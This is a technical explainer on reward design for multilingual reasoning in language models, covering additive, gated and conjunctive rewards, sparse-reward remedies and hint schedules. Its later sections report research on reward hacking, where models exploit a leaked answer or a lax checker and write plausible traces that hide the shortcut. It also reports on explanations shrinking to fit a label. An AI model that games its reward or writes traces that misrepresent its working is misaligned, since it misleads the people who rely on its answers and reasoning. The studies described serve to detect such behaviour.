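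A bonus of 0.1 should keep a model reasoning in the target language only if reasoning in English is less than 10 points more accurate. For the smallest model, a rough estimate of this gap comes from subtracting M-Thinker's accuracy from that of a copy that reasoned in English after training on correct answers. The estimate is 16 points in Korean and about 11 in each of the other languages, so the bonus was most likely to fail in Korean.

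But the same estimate for Qwen3-1.7B in Korean is almost 15 points, and that model kept reasoning in Korean. The outcome must also depend on how often a model uses each language early in training, because training can't reinforce English responses that the model has stopped writing. Mistral's own model may have needed only a small bonus because Mistral trained it in French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, which all have plenty of text to learn from.

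### An experiment with three of the rewards

Li and colleagues compared rewards more directly in September 2026. They started with a Qwen3-4B model they had already trained to imitate 43,218 worked solutions in six languages.

From that checkpoint, they ran reinforcement learning twice on 16,754 problems in the six languages. One run rewarded only correct answers. The other used the additive reward for 200 steps and then the gated reward. Both runs used PPO instead of GRPO, so they calculated each advantage by comparing the reward with a second network's prediction rather than a group average.

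The test had 70 competition problems, each attempted 16 times in every language. A response counted as a success only if its answer was correct, at least half of its reasoning was in the requested language, and it finished without looping. The table averages the results for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

| Stage | Correct | In the requested language | Unfinished or looping | Successful | Problems with a success in 16 attempts |
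|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| After imitating solutions | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 84.6% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 15.4% |
| Additive, then gated reward | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 81.7% |

The language term changed the language score by 91 points and barely changed accuracy. The two runs also differed in other settings, including the length limit and the number of steps, but it's hard to see how any of those could have made one model go back to English.

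The correctness-only run also shows that drift can begin from very little English. The model reasoned in the requested language 99.4% of the time at the start, but training on correct answers still returned it to English when the requested language was Spanish, French or Arabic. It solved no problems in those three languages in 16 attempts, compared with 7.1% in Russian and 70.0% in Chinese.

Both runs ended at about 60% accuracy, so reasoning in the requested language barely lowered accuracy at this stage. The model had already lost 15 points while learning to imitate solutions. A copy that imitated only English solutions lost about as much accuracy in English, so that earlier loss wasn't specific to other languages.

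The additive and gated phases together didn't raise the success rate, which was 60.2% before them and 60.0% after. They turned unfinished responses into finished but mostly wrong ones, and wrong answers in the requested language rose from 18% to 39% of responses. The change has some value, since a short wrong answer takes less computation than an endless loop and a user can check it. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fluent wrong answer may also mislead someone who would have noticed a loop.

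The reward also taught a narrow habit that failed when the question was in one language and the model was told to reason in another. When the researchers gave the model problems in English and told it to reason in Russian, it complied 94.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 9.2% afterwards. During training, the question and the instruction had always been in the same language, so the model could earn the language credit without using the instruction.

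### Did wrong answers exploit the additive reward?

Li and colleagues switched from the additive reward to the gated one because wrong answers were receiving between 44% and 82% of the total reward, with a peak of 92% early on. The language scores of these answers rose to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed low. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was getting the language reward without solving the problems, and that the gate prevents this.

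The figures are striking, but they follow largely from the formula. Suppose that every response is in the right language and that a share p is correct. Correct responses earn 1 each and wrong ones earn 0.3, so:

share of reward paid to wrong answers = 0.3(1 − p) / (0.3 + 0.7p)

Late in the additive phase, 20.5% of the training responses were correct and in the right language. With p = 0.205, the formula gives 54%. A range of 44% to 82% corresponds to accuracies from 28% down to 6%, which are normal for hard problems. A model that tried to solve every problem and usually failed would produce the same shares.

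Rewarding wrong answers also doesn't necessarily reinforce them. If every response earns 0.3 for language, PPO's second network learns to predict that 0.3, which is then subtracted when the advantage is calculated. GRPO subtracts the group average, with the same effect. The language credit changes the model only when some responses earn more of it than others. Response length shows no sign of exploitation either. A model that no longer worked through the problems might write much shorter responses, but the average was 1,960 tokens late in the additive phase and 1,983 late in the gated phase.

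The differences in the test results are too small to favor either the additive or the gated reward. After the additive phase, the model succeeded at least once on 83.4% of the 350 combinations of problem and language, compared with 81.7% after gating, a difference of six combinations. Some test problems also appeared in the training data, but removing them leaves a similar gap, 80.4% against 78.2%. The average share of generated tokens that belonged to a successful solution was slightly higher after gating, at 35% compared with 34% before.

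During training, the share of responses that were correct and in the right language rose from 20.5% in the additive phase to 43.8% in the gated phase. But the gated phase continued from the additive checkpoint, ran for at least four times as many steps, and used half the length limit and twice the batch size. The extra training could explain the whole improvement. Li and colleagues ran each procedure with only one random seed and say that the additive and gated results are not a matched comparison.

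This experiment therefore strongly supports including language in the reward but only weakly supports gating it. A fair comparison would train copies of the same checkpoint with the additive, gated and conjunctive rewards, keep all other settings the same, and repeat each run with different seeds.

### Can partial credit reinforce failed solutions?

A more direct way to tell whether a reward reinforces wrong answers is to count how many of them have positive advantages. Garg and Venkatesh (2025) did this for GRPO in *The Peril of Preference*. They argue that most responses to a hard problem fail, so the group's average reward is low, and a response that fails slightly less badly can score above it. GRPO then makes that response more likely even though it is wrong.

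They tested this by training Qwen3-8B to judge computer programs. The model read a programming question with two candidate solutions and rated each from 0 to 10. The reward rose as the difference between the ratings moved towards the right verdict. In one early batch of 512 rollouts, 18% were failures that still received positive advantages.

Their remedy, called CoRPO, changes the baseline:

baseline = the larger of the group's mean reward and the lowest reward that counts as correct

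As long as most responses fail, the baseline stays at the pass mark, so no failed response can have a positive advantage. Once the group's average rises above the pass mark, the method works like GRPO again and favors the best of the correct responses.

The results were mixed. On held-out pairs like those in training, CoRPO scored 83.2% against GRPO's 87.1% when the first solution was correct, and both scored 86.3% when the second was. On a different test, where both solutions were correct or both were incorrect, CoRPO was about six points better in each case. That test contained only 98 pairs, so each gain amounts to about three pairs. Garg and Venkatesh suggest that CoRPO learned more slowly because they hadn't adjusted the other settings for its smaller advantages.

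The same thing can happen with partial credit for language. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong, one in Korean and three in English. Under the additive rule, their rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, and the Korean response gets an advantage of +1.73. That is as large as A's advantage under the conjunctive rule, even though A solved the problem.

This is less clearly harmful than the partial credit in the programming task. That credit went to verdicts that were less wrong, which is only a step towards what the trainer wants, whereas the trainer wants reasoning in Korean for its own sake. The update also makes the response's bad mathematics more likely, but different wrong answers contain different mistakes, so over thousands of questions the reinforced responses should mainly have the language in common.

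The risk is that many wrong answers will share the same shortcut. A model might learn, for instance, that short, simple Korean sentences reliably earn the language credit, and then put less effort into problems it seldom solves. The response lengths in Li and colleagues' experiment don't suggest this, but they didn't count how many wrong answers received positive advantages.

CoRPO's baseline could be a compromise between adding and gating. If the pass mark were 0.7, the wrong Korean answer above would have an advantage of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 before any scaling, and the wrong English answers would have −0.7. Training would discourage all four answers, but the Korean one less. None of these experiments used this baseline with a language reward.

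### How errors in the checks add up

So far the checks have been perfect. Real ones make mistakes, and a conjunctive reward gives a good response three chances to fail. If each check independently rejects 5% of good responses, the share that passes is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

The reward therefore misses about 14% of good responses, assuming the three checks make mistakes independently. The total would be 5% if all three wrongly rejected the same responses, and 15% if no two wrongly rejected the same one.

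Actual error rates can be much higher than 5%. Math-Verify has 88% recall on Skywork-OR1, and a language check with a 90% pass mark has an estimated 74% pass rate. Together, they would let through only 65% of good responses.

In GRPO these mistakes matter even when the model has mastered a question. If all eight responses in a group are good, they should all earn 1 and produce no update. With a single check that rejects 5% of good responses, the chance that at least one of the eight fails is 34%. With three such checks it is 71%. When exactly one fails, its advantage is −2.65, so training strongly discourages a good response. Random mistakes should roughly cancel over many questions and mainly add noise, but systematic ones, such as always rejecting decimal commas, don't cancel.

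False positives behave differently, because a bad response must pass every check it should fail. Suppose each check wrongly accepts 5% of the responses it should reject and still rejects 5% of those it should accept. The table shows how often a bad response earns the conjunctive reward.

| Checks the response should fail | Chance that it earns the reward |
|---|---|
| One | 4.5% |
| Two | 0.24% |
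| Three | 0.0125% |

Combining the checks protects very well against responses with several faults, but very little against a response with only one. Response B is well formed and correct, so it passes the format and answer checks and gets the full reward if the language detector misses its English reasoning. The combined reward is therefore no better at keeping out English reasoning than the language detector alone.

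When the language detector wrongly rejects a good response, gating penalises it less than a conjunctive reward does. Suppose a group contains two correct Korean responses and two wrong ones, and the detector mislabels one of the correct responses as English. The conjunctive rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mislabelled response gets an advantage of −0.58. The gated rewards are 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, which give it an advantage of +0.63, so training still reinforces it.

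But those are the same gated rewards and advantages as in the original group, where B did reason in English. The program receives the same three results in both cases, so any leniency toward the detector's mistakes applies equally to English reasoning. Gating makes more sense when the detector often rejects good responses and the model seldom uses English. The conjunctive rule makes more sense when the detector is reliable and the main risk is that the model will reason in English, provided that enough responses pass for the model to learn from them.

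## What happens when almost no response passes all three checks?

With a pass-or-fail reward, a model learns from the difference between responses that pass and responses that fail. When almost every response fails, the reward is called sparse. Most GRPO groups then contain only zero rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. Requiring a response to pass all three checks makes the reward sparser than requiring one, and the problem is worst in languages the model seldom uses.

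Trainers can give hints, use easier questions or award partial credit. In the published results, most of the gain comes from getting the model to use the right language, and the more elaborate remedies add a few points.

### How often does a whole group fail?

Suppose each response passes all three checks with probability p, independently of the other responses in its group of G. Then:

chance that no response passes = (1 − p)^G

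chance that every response passes = p^G

If all the responses in a group pass or all of them fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If each of the G responses in a group passes independently with probability p, the share of groups the model can learn from is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

A model might give the right answer 30% of the time, follow the format 90% of the time and use the right language 50% of the time. If these are independent, a response passes all three checks with probability p = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135. With eight rollouts per question, the chance that none passes is 0.865⁸, or 31%. The table shows how this chance changes with the share of responses in the right language.

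| Reward | p | Groups with no pass | Groups where all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 0.3 | 6% | almost none |
| Three checks, right language 50% of the time | 0.135 | 31% | almost none |
| Three checks, right language 10% of the time | 0.027 | 80% | almost none |
| Three checks, right language 2.5% of the time | 0.007 | 95% | almost none |
| Three checks, question nearly mastered | 0.95 | almost none | 66% |

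Larger groups help, but they require more compute. If responses are in the right language only 2.5% of the time, a group would need about 103 rollouts to have an even chance of containing at least one that passes all three checks.

The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model answers half of the questions correctly 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is still 30%, but if it uses the right language 50% of the time, the share of groups with no passing response rises from 31% to 54%.

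Treating the checks as independent is also doubtful, as results in *Think Natively* show. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote 16.6% of its responses to French MMATH problems in French, and 64.5% of its answers were correct. If the two were independent, 10.7% of responses would be both correct and in French, but 14.0% were. In Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Thai, the actual share was 33% to 50% higher than the product of the two rates.

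A likely reason is that the model stays in the user's language on easy problems and switches to English on hard ones. If so, hard questions have even fewer passes than the product suggests. Format and accuracy are also linked, because an unboxed answer counts as wrong. Multiplying by 90% may therefore count the same failure twice.

### What a zero hides

A sparse reward also ignores partial successes. When no response in a group passes, GRPO treats a correct solution written in English instead of the required language the same as random characters.

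With the same figures, when the model uses the right language 2.5% of the time, 91% of the groups with no pass contain at least one response that is correct and well formed but in the wrong language. When it uses the right language half the time, 74% still do. In most of these groups, the model can already solve the problem but hasn't produced a solution in the language of the question.

Giving credit for those English solutions would provide some reward in the empty groups, but it would also push the model towards English. The remedies below are meant to produce more full passes or to reward the right language separately.

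### Hints that shrink during training

LANG, the method that Fan and colleagues built around their three-check reward, gives the model part of a worked solution in the question's language. The solutions come from DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini translated the problems and traces, and people checked and corrected the translations.

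During training, the prompt contains the question followed by the first part of its trace. For the Korean question about the divisors of 196, the hint might end after factorising 196 as 2² × 7² in Korean. This helps because some of the mathematics is already done and the model is continuing a Korean text.

The hints shrink on a cosine schedule. At step t of a schedule that lasts T steps:

share of the trace shown = ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

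For a trace of 2,000 tokens, the model would get the full trace at the start, the first 1,707 tokens a quarter of the way through, the first 1,000 at the halfway point, the first 293 at three-quarters and none at the end. The schedule therefore removes little at first, when the model needs the most help.

Fan and colleagues use a second rule to decide when to stop giving hints. They divide the languages into three groups by how much text is available in them. For each group, they track the share of questions for which at least one rollout has a positive advantage, and smooth it by averaging each new value with the previous smoothed value. Once the smoothed share reaches a threshold, they stop giving hints to that group. Languages in which the model struggles should therefore keep their hints for longer.

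A threshold of 0.4 worked best. With eight rollouts per question, and if all questions were equally hard, the measure would reach 0.4 when about 6% of rollouts passed. But it would also fall below 0.4 when more than about 94% passed, because a group in which all eight rollouts pass has no positive advantages either. Early in training, when the prompt contains most of the solution, a low value could mean that the questions are too easy rather than too hard.

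### Why not keep the hints?

Before designing LANG, Fan and colleagues tried an existing method, QUESTA, which puts a fixed portion of a solution in every training prompt as a hint. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and compared it with ordinary GRPO. The model trained with hints earned a higher reward during training but scored lower on MMATH, where it had no hints. Its responses also became much longer, mainly because it repeated itself.

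The two results are consistent because the model was rewarded for an easier task than the one it was tested on. A model that always sees the factorisation of 196 gets its reward for multiplying 3 by 3. It gets little practice at deciding to factorise or at writing the opening lines in Korean, both of which it has to do on the test. Fan and colleagues suggest that the problem is worse in low-resource languages, where the model struggles most to earn a reward without the hint.

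### How much do the hints add?

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMATH. The second column counts correct answers in any language, and the third counts only those that are also in the language of the question. Both are averages over ten languages, including English. The last column leaves English out.

| Training | Correct | Correct and in the right language | The same, without English |
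|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| GRPO, format and accuracy rewards | 28.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with a language reward added | 26.7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| LANG | 29.4% | 28.6% | 28.3% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a language reward. Without it, the model got better at mathematics but gave almost no correct answers in the other nine languages. The hints then added 2.3 points on average. Thai and Vietnamese gained 4.9 points each, while Korean lost 0.4 and Chinese lost 2.2.

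A first success is also easier to get than you would expect from the untrained model's 6.0%. When Fan and colleagues told the model to solve each problem in the language of the question, it scored 21.1% without any training.

The LANG paper reports an overall gain of 24.1% on MMATH but names two different baselines for it. The introduction names "vanilla GRPO", which the appendix defines as GRPO with only format and accuracy rewards. The results section names the version with a language reward. Only the second baseline fits the numbers, since LANG's score on the 7B model is more than eight times that of vanilla GRPO.

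The 24.1% is the average of four relative gains. For the three Qwen models, these are about 5%, 9% and 5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain is 77%, because LANG scored 11.5% and the baseline 6.5%. But the untrained Llama model scored 10.5%, so the baseline's training made it worse, and LANG raised its score by only one percentage point.

Sparse rewards alone can't have caused that drop, because a group with equal rewards doesn't change the model. The damage must have come from the groups that contained passes, or from something else in the run. A single pass among eight rollouts has an advantage of +2.65, so a few lucky responses could have had a large influence. Llama also fell to 5.5% with only the format and accuracy rewards, so the language check can't be the whole cause.

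Other results raise doubts about how the method works:

- **The switch.** Fan and colleagues expected that removing hints early would suit high-resource languages and harm low-resource ones. But lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 cost the high-resource languages 7.3 points and the low-resource ones only 1.5. This was on PolyMath, a benchmark that covers several levels of difficulty. These group averages are also higher than the ones that follow from the main PolyMath results, so it isn't clear what they measure.
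- **The translations.** When NLLB-200, an open translation model, translated the training data instead of GPT-4o-mini, LANG scored 25.1% on MMATH. That is lower than the 26.3% that the language reward achieved without hints, though that run used the better translations.
- **The hardest languages.** On PolyMath, the 7B model's score in Swahili was 2.2% before training, 2.5% with the language reward and 3.4% with LANG. In Bengali, it was 11.8%, 9.0% and 11.0%, so LANG didn't fully recover what training had lost.

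Hints probably do help a little. They have not yet solved the problem in the languages where a reward is likely to be sparsest.

### Getting the first responses in the right language

A response in the wrong language can't pass all three checks, so an obvious remedy is to raise the share of responses in the right language before training. The easiest way is to instruct the model to reason in the language of the question, but not every model follows the instruction. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the models in *Think Natively*, reasoned in the question's language in 0% of its responses to questions in the five training languages, with or without an instruction.

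Starting the trace with the question restated in the right language worked far better. It raised the share of responses in that language to 96.4%, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 71.4%. Without any training, 68.8% of responses were both correct and in the right language, compared with 71.2% after the full M-Thinker training.

Supervised training on worked solutions, often called a cold start, has a more lasting effect, though the amount matters. M-Thinker's cold start used about 20,000 correct solutions in five languages but raised the 7B model's share of responses in the right language only from 8% to 14%. The Qwen3-4B model in the earlier comparison of additive and gated rewards trained on 43,218 solutions and reached 99.4%. Even 300 examples per language helped LANG, whose performance fell by 3.0% without them.

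But imitation is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on multilingual solutions, its PolyMath score fell from 12.7% to 4.8%.

Earlier training can also help even when it doesn't raise the starting success rate. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions, solved fewer puzzles than the base version before this training (10.1% against 17.9%) but more after it (99.1% against 94.3%).

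Dobler and colleagues avoid the problem with their 2.5% floor, which excludes languages that a model hardly uses at the start. Even at this floor, only about 18% of groups of eight would contain a response in the target language, or about 12 groups in a training step of 64 questions, and fewer would contain a correct one. The floor makes failed runs less likely, but speakers of the excluded languages get no model that reasons in their language.

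### Choosing questions the model sometimes solves

Another approach is to train only on questions that produce both passes and failures. DAPO, a training method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full.

This keeps each update at full size, but it doesn't make a pass more likely. In the example where 31% of groups are empty, the trainer has to generate about 1.5 groups for each useful one. When 95% are empty, it has to generate 19, or about 150 responses.

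Resampling can also remove too much data in the languages that most need training. Suppose half of the questions are in French and half in Swahili, and the model answers in the right language 50% of the time for French questions and 2.5% of the time for Swahili ones. If everything else is equal, 93% of the groups that remain will be in French. Setting a quota for each language prevents this.

Before each round of M-Thinker's training, the model answers every candidate question eight times. The trainer keeps only questions with at least one full pass and at least one failure, then picks 3,000 of these per language. The second round selects questions using the improved model, which can solve harder ones. In the five training languages, this round raised the 7B model's score from 57.0% to 63.3%, although it also allowed longer responses.

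Dobler and colleagues adjust the difficulty of their questions during training. Their problem generator starts each task at its easiest level, makes it harder when more than 70% of the last 32 rollouts are correct, and can make it easier again when fewer than 10% are. They also dropped tasks on which a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, failed all eight attempts.

These thresholds suit groups of eight responses, because about 57% of groups contain both right and wrong answers at a success rate of 10%, and about 94% do at 70%. But the thresholds depend only on how often answers are correct, so a model could stay between them while reasoning entirely in English. The method also requires problems that a program can generate at any difficulty, and these are easier to produce for arithmetic and puzzles than for competition mathematics.

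Useful groups don't guarantee that the learning carries over to other problems. After this training with a reward for English reasoning, three Qwen3 models that had already been trained further lost 12 to 16 points on PolyMath's harder levels in the language of their training prompts. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the loss, so the choice of easy problems can't be the only cause.

### Rewarding agreement with English reasoning

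M-Thinker also rewards a correct solution for agreeing with an English one, by adding an agreement score from 0 to 1 to the 1 for a correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key intermediate results in one of M-Thinker's own correct English solutions, then calculates what share of them also appear in the solution in the other language. For counting the divisors of 196, the key results might be the factorisation, the product 3 × 3 and the answer 9. A Korean solution that contains all three gets a reward of 2. One that correctly lists the nine divisors one by one matches only the final answer, so it gets about 1.33.

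The agreement score therefore favors the English route even when another route is valid. But it can separate responses in a group where all eight pass, which the model would learn nothing from under a pass-or-fail reward. It doesn't help when every answer is wrong, because only correct answers earn it.

M-Thinker's reward helps when almost no response passes all three checks because it gives −1 to any response that fails the format or language check. Like the small credit for wrong answers in *R3S*, this lets the model learn to use Korean before it solves any problems in Korean. If the model uses the right language 2.5% of the time and the right format 90% of the time, about 17% of groups of eight responses contain at least one that passes both checks, but only 5% contain one that also has the right answer.

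*Think Natively* tests each part of the method by removing it. The table shows the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMATH responses that were both correct and in the right language.

| Version | Five training languages | All ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, first round | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Without the agreement score | 31.7% | 34.4% |
| Without the cold start | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| Without the question filter | 33.7% | 34.6% |
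| Without the language check | 0.0% | 9.3% |

As with LANG, the language check matters far more than any other part, and removing any of the others lowers the score by at most four points. Even without the cold start, the model used the right language in 99.2% of its responses in the five training languages.

After the cold start, the model wrote none of its responses to the Korean test problems in Korean, but after the first round of training it wrote 98.2% of them in Korean. The question filter had selected Korean training questions on which the model sometimes succeeded, which presumably gave training some successful responses to reinforce.

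With a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and a bonus of only 0.1 for the right language, the same model ended up using the right language in 0% of its responses in all five training languages. With the same rewards, the 7B model ended at 0% only in Korean, where it had started at 0.6%, and at 90% or more in the other four. A low starting share can't fully explain the 0% results, because the smaller model had started at about 50% in French and Portuguese.

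The agreement score has weaker support than the language check. Human experts' ratings correlated well with DeepSeek-V3's (0.88 on average), but they covered only 30 examples per language. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-7B lowered the average over ten languages to 32.9%, which is worse than using no agreement score. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the M-Thinker method, it scored 24.4% on MMATH, below the 26.3% from GRPO with a language reward. They used different training data for the two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

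### When does partial credit work better than pass or fail?

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on logic puzzles that each have several blanks to fill. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 if every blank was right and 0 otherwise, and the partial reward was the share of blanks that were right.

On knights-and-knaves puzzles, the pass-or-fail reward gave the best final result. The untrained base model solved 17.9% of the test puzzles. At that rate, about 37% of the five-response training groups would contain no complete solution. That is close to the 31% in the first example, so a reward can be fairly sparse and still work well.

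Puzzles from Logic Puzzle Baron ask the solver to fill in a grid. The model rarely completed a whole grid, and with the pass-or-fail reward its performance collapsed within 200 steps. With the partial reward, performance reached 38.6% after 200 steps and then declined slightly.

A combined requirement quickly becomes hard to meet as parts are added. If a model fills each of a grid's 20 cells correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets only about 1% of grids entirely right. The answer key, which DeepSeek-R1 supplied, may have made this worse, because a perfect solution gets no reward if even one cell in the key is wrong.

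The collapse went beyond grid puzzles. After training with the pass-or-fail reward, the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 56.4% to 41.8%. As with Llama, groups in which every response scored zero can't have caused this directly. The few groups with a pass may have had too much influence, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Li and colleagues also tried a reward rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and report that it eventually did better than the ordinary partial reward on the grid puzzles. They suggest that rescaling amplifies the differences between responses, but GRPO's advantage formula cancels the rescaling, so rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as −1, 0 and 1. If the training followed the published formulas, the gap between those two runs comes from chance, and other gaps of that size in the experiment could too. The collapse is harder to attribute to chance,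 because they describe it as consistent.

Partial credit for puzzle cells differs from partial credit for language, but the results still suggest choosing the reward by how often the model passes. During the first few steps, a trainer could measure the share of groups that contain both passes and failures. The trainer could give separate credit for language while that share is close to zero, then switch to the strict reward once passes are common. The experiment that moved from an additive to a gated reward followed a similar order, but it had no comparison run with a strict reward from the start.

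## Does passing all three checks show that the reasoning is sound?

Passing all three checks doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, because none of them examines the argument. A response can earn the full reward with a false derivation or none at all.

### A false rule that gives the right answer

Suppose a model answers the Korean question about the divisors of 196 with this trace and then boxes 9:

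> 196 = 2² × 7²이다. 양의 약수의 개수는 서로 다른 소인수의 합과 같으므로 2 + 7 = 9이다.

In English, the second sentence is "The number of positive divisors equals the sum of the distinct prime factors, so it is 2 + 7 = 9." This rule is false. It happens to give the right answer for 196, but it gives 7 for 100, which is 2² × 5² and has 9 divisors.

All four of these Korean traces would earn 1:

| Trace, in translation | Is it sound? |
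|---|---|
| A divisor contains 2 zero, one or two times, and the same for 7, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 | yes |
| Testing every number up to 14 gives 1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14, so there are 9 | yes |
| The number of divisors is the sum of the primes, 2 + 7 = 9 | no, the rule is false |
| Counting the divisors carefully gives the answer, 9 | there is no argument |

If a group of eight responses contains the first trace, the third trace and six failures, both passing responses get an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces the false rule as much as the correct one.

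A varied set of questions mostly corrects this, because the false rule gives the wrong answer for 100, 36 and nearly every other number, so it soon starts losing rewards. Varied questions don't help with the fourth trace. If the model can count divisors without writing anything down, it will also be right about 100 and 36, and the reward will never favor showing the work. The answer check therefore protects fairly well against unreliable methods, but not at all against a reliable method that the trace leaves out.

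### When explanations shrink

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta used GRPO to train models to decide whether online content broke a policy. When the reward depended only on the final label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became a nearly empty remark followed by "true" or "false".

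The shrinking also made the number of factual errors misleading. It fell as training went on, but mainly because the models made fewer factual statements. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models didn't get better at understanding the policy and increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label. Training first on worked examples kept the explanations well organized, but they contained more claims that the policy didn't support.

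This is direct evidence that a reward for answers can leave a model's reasoning with little content. The danger is probably smaller in mathematics, because a model guessing between two labels earns the reward half the time on balanced data, whereas few guesses at a whole number would be right. Some of the lost words may also have contributed nothing to accuracy. In the multilingual mathematics runs that compared additive and gated rewards, the average response length hardly changed.

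To address this, Liu and colleagues had a learned judge score the reasoning against a rubric based on the policy. This rewards the argument directly, but brings back a judge that the model can learn to fool.

### Shortcuts on hard problems

Shortcuts are much more common on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that skip the step a problem is meant to test, for example by guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1%, depending on which model wrote them.

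In one case, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It stopped the analysis partway through, gave the correct answer, a parabola, from memory, and added a two-line justification.

The percentages are rough. Compared with experts' labels on 300 solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which is true only where shortcuts are common. If only 10% of solutions were shortcuts, the panel would flag about 21%. The increase with difficulty is more convincing. Without seeing the panel's verdicts, the experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the hard problems they labelled, although the sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions.

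A shortcut in this sense can still be sound. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. The model estimated the size of the primes, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer.

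Ren and colleagues used a program to check each step of solutions that had correct answers. It found an error in about 85% of the shortcut solutions but also in 53% of the honest ones, so an error was weak evidence of a shortcut. The remaining shortcut solutions had no faulty step to find.

Ren and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a possible cause, but say this is a conjecture. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that admits it can't solve a problem gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so it loses nothing by guessing. If guesses are right 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight guesses will contain at least one correct answer, which training will then reinforce.

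Their comparison of model versions gives the conjecture little support. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini. Claude Opus's share fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% in the newest version tested. If training on final answers were the main cause, newer models, which have presumably had more of it, should take more shortcuts. But the versions differ in many other ways, so only a controlled training experiment could settle the question.

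### Traces that leave the shortcut out

A model can write a long, orderly trace and still take a shortcut to its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted shortcuts in training and looked at what the models wrote. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number.

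One model had to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. Its trace ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. That product is 96, but the right answer is 48, which the disguised problem number had revealed. The trace reads like ordinary working with a mistake in the last line. Like the false rule about divisors, it would pass the format and answer checks, and if it were in Korean, it would pass the language check too.

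To detect such cases, Wang and colleagues cut the trace off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often it earns the reward. They call the method TRACE. Suppose two models give these results on the same problem:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs its working | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |
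| Model that copies the answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

A large area means that the model could have answered early, so most of the trace was unnecessary. In one test on mathematics problems, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the traces scored about 0.7. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller model that read the traces scored below 0.1. Trace length didn't help detect cheating, because it changed in much the same way whether or not the model was cheating.

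These are real failures in trained models, but the researchers built the loopholes and made them easy to find. A large area can also occur without the model exploiting a loophole. A capable model may know that 196 has nine divisors before it writes a word, and its trace could still be a sound proof.

LANG's first hints are close to the disguised answer, because a complete worked solution would normally include the answer. A model could copy that answer and write any Korean text around it. Copying no longer earns the reward once the hints are gone, but Fan and colleagues don't report a test of whether any of the habit remains.

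### Does a Korean trace reflect what the model computes?

Even a Korean trace that appears to show the model's actual reasoning might be a translation of work the model did in some other form. Fan and colleagues tried to rule this out by examining the model's internals.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and normally only the last layer's state becomes a word. The logit lens applies the final conversion early:

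token scores at layer k = output matrix × normalised hidden state at layer k

Fan and colleagues decoded successive layers this way for MMATH questions and measured how often the decoded text was in the language of the question. After training with LANG, the rate stayed high across the layers. They take this to confirm that the model reasons internally in the target language, rather than in English with the result converted at the end.

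In the Hindi experiment from *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, however, the same technique showed mostly Latin-script tokens until the last few layers. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies as suggesting that models reason in a shared internal space and then translate into the target language. On that account, a model can find the right answer in its middle layers and still fail to express it in the user's language.

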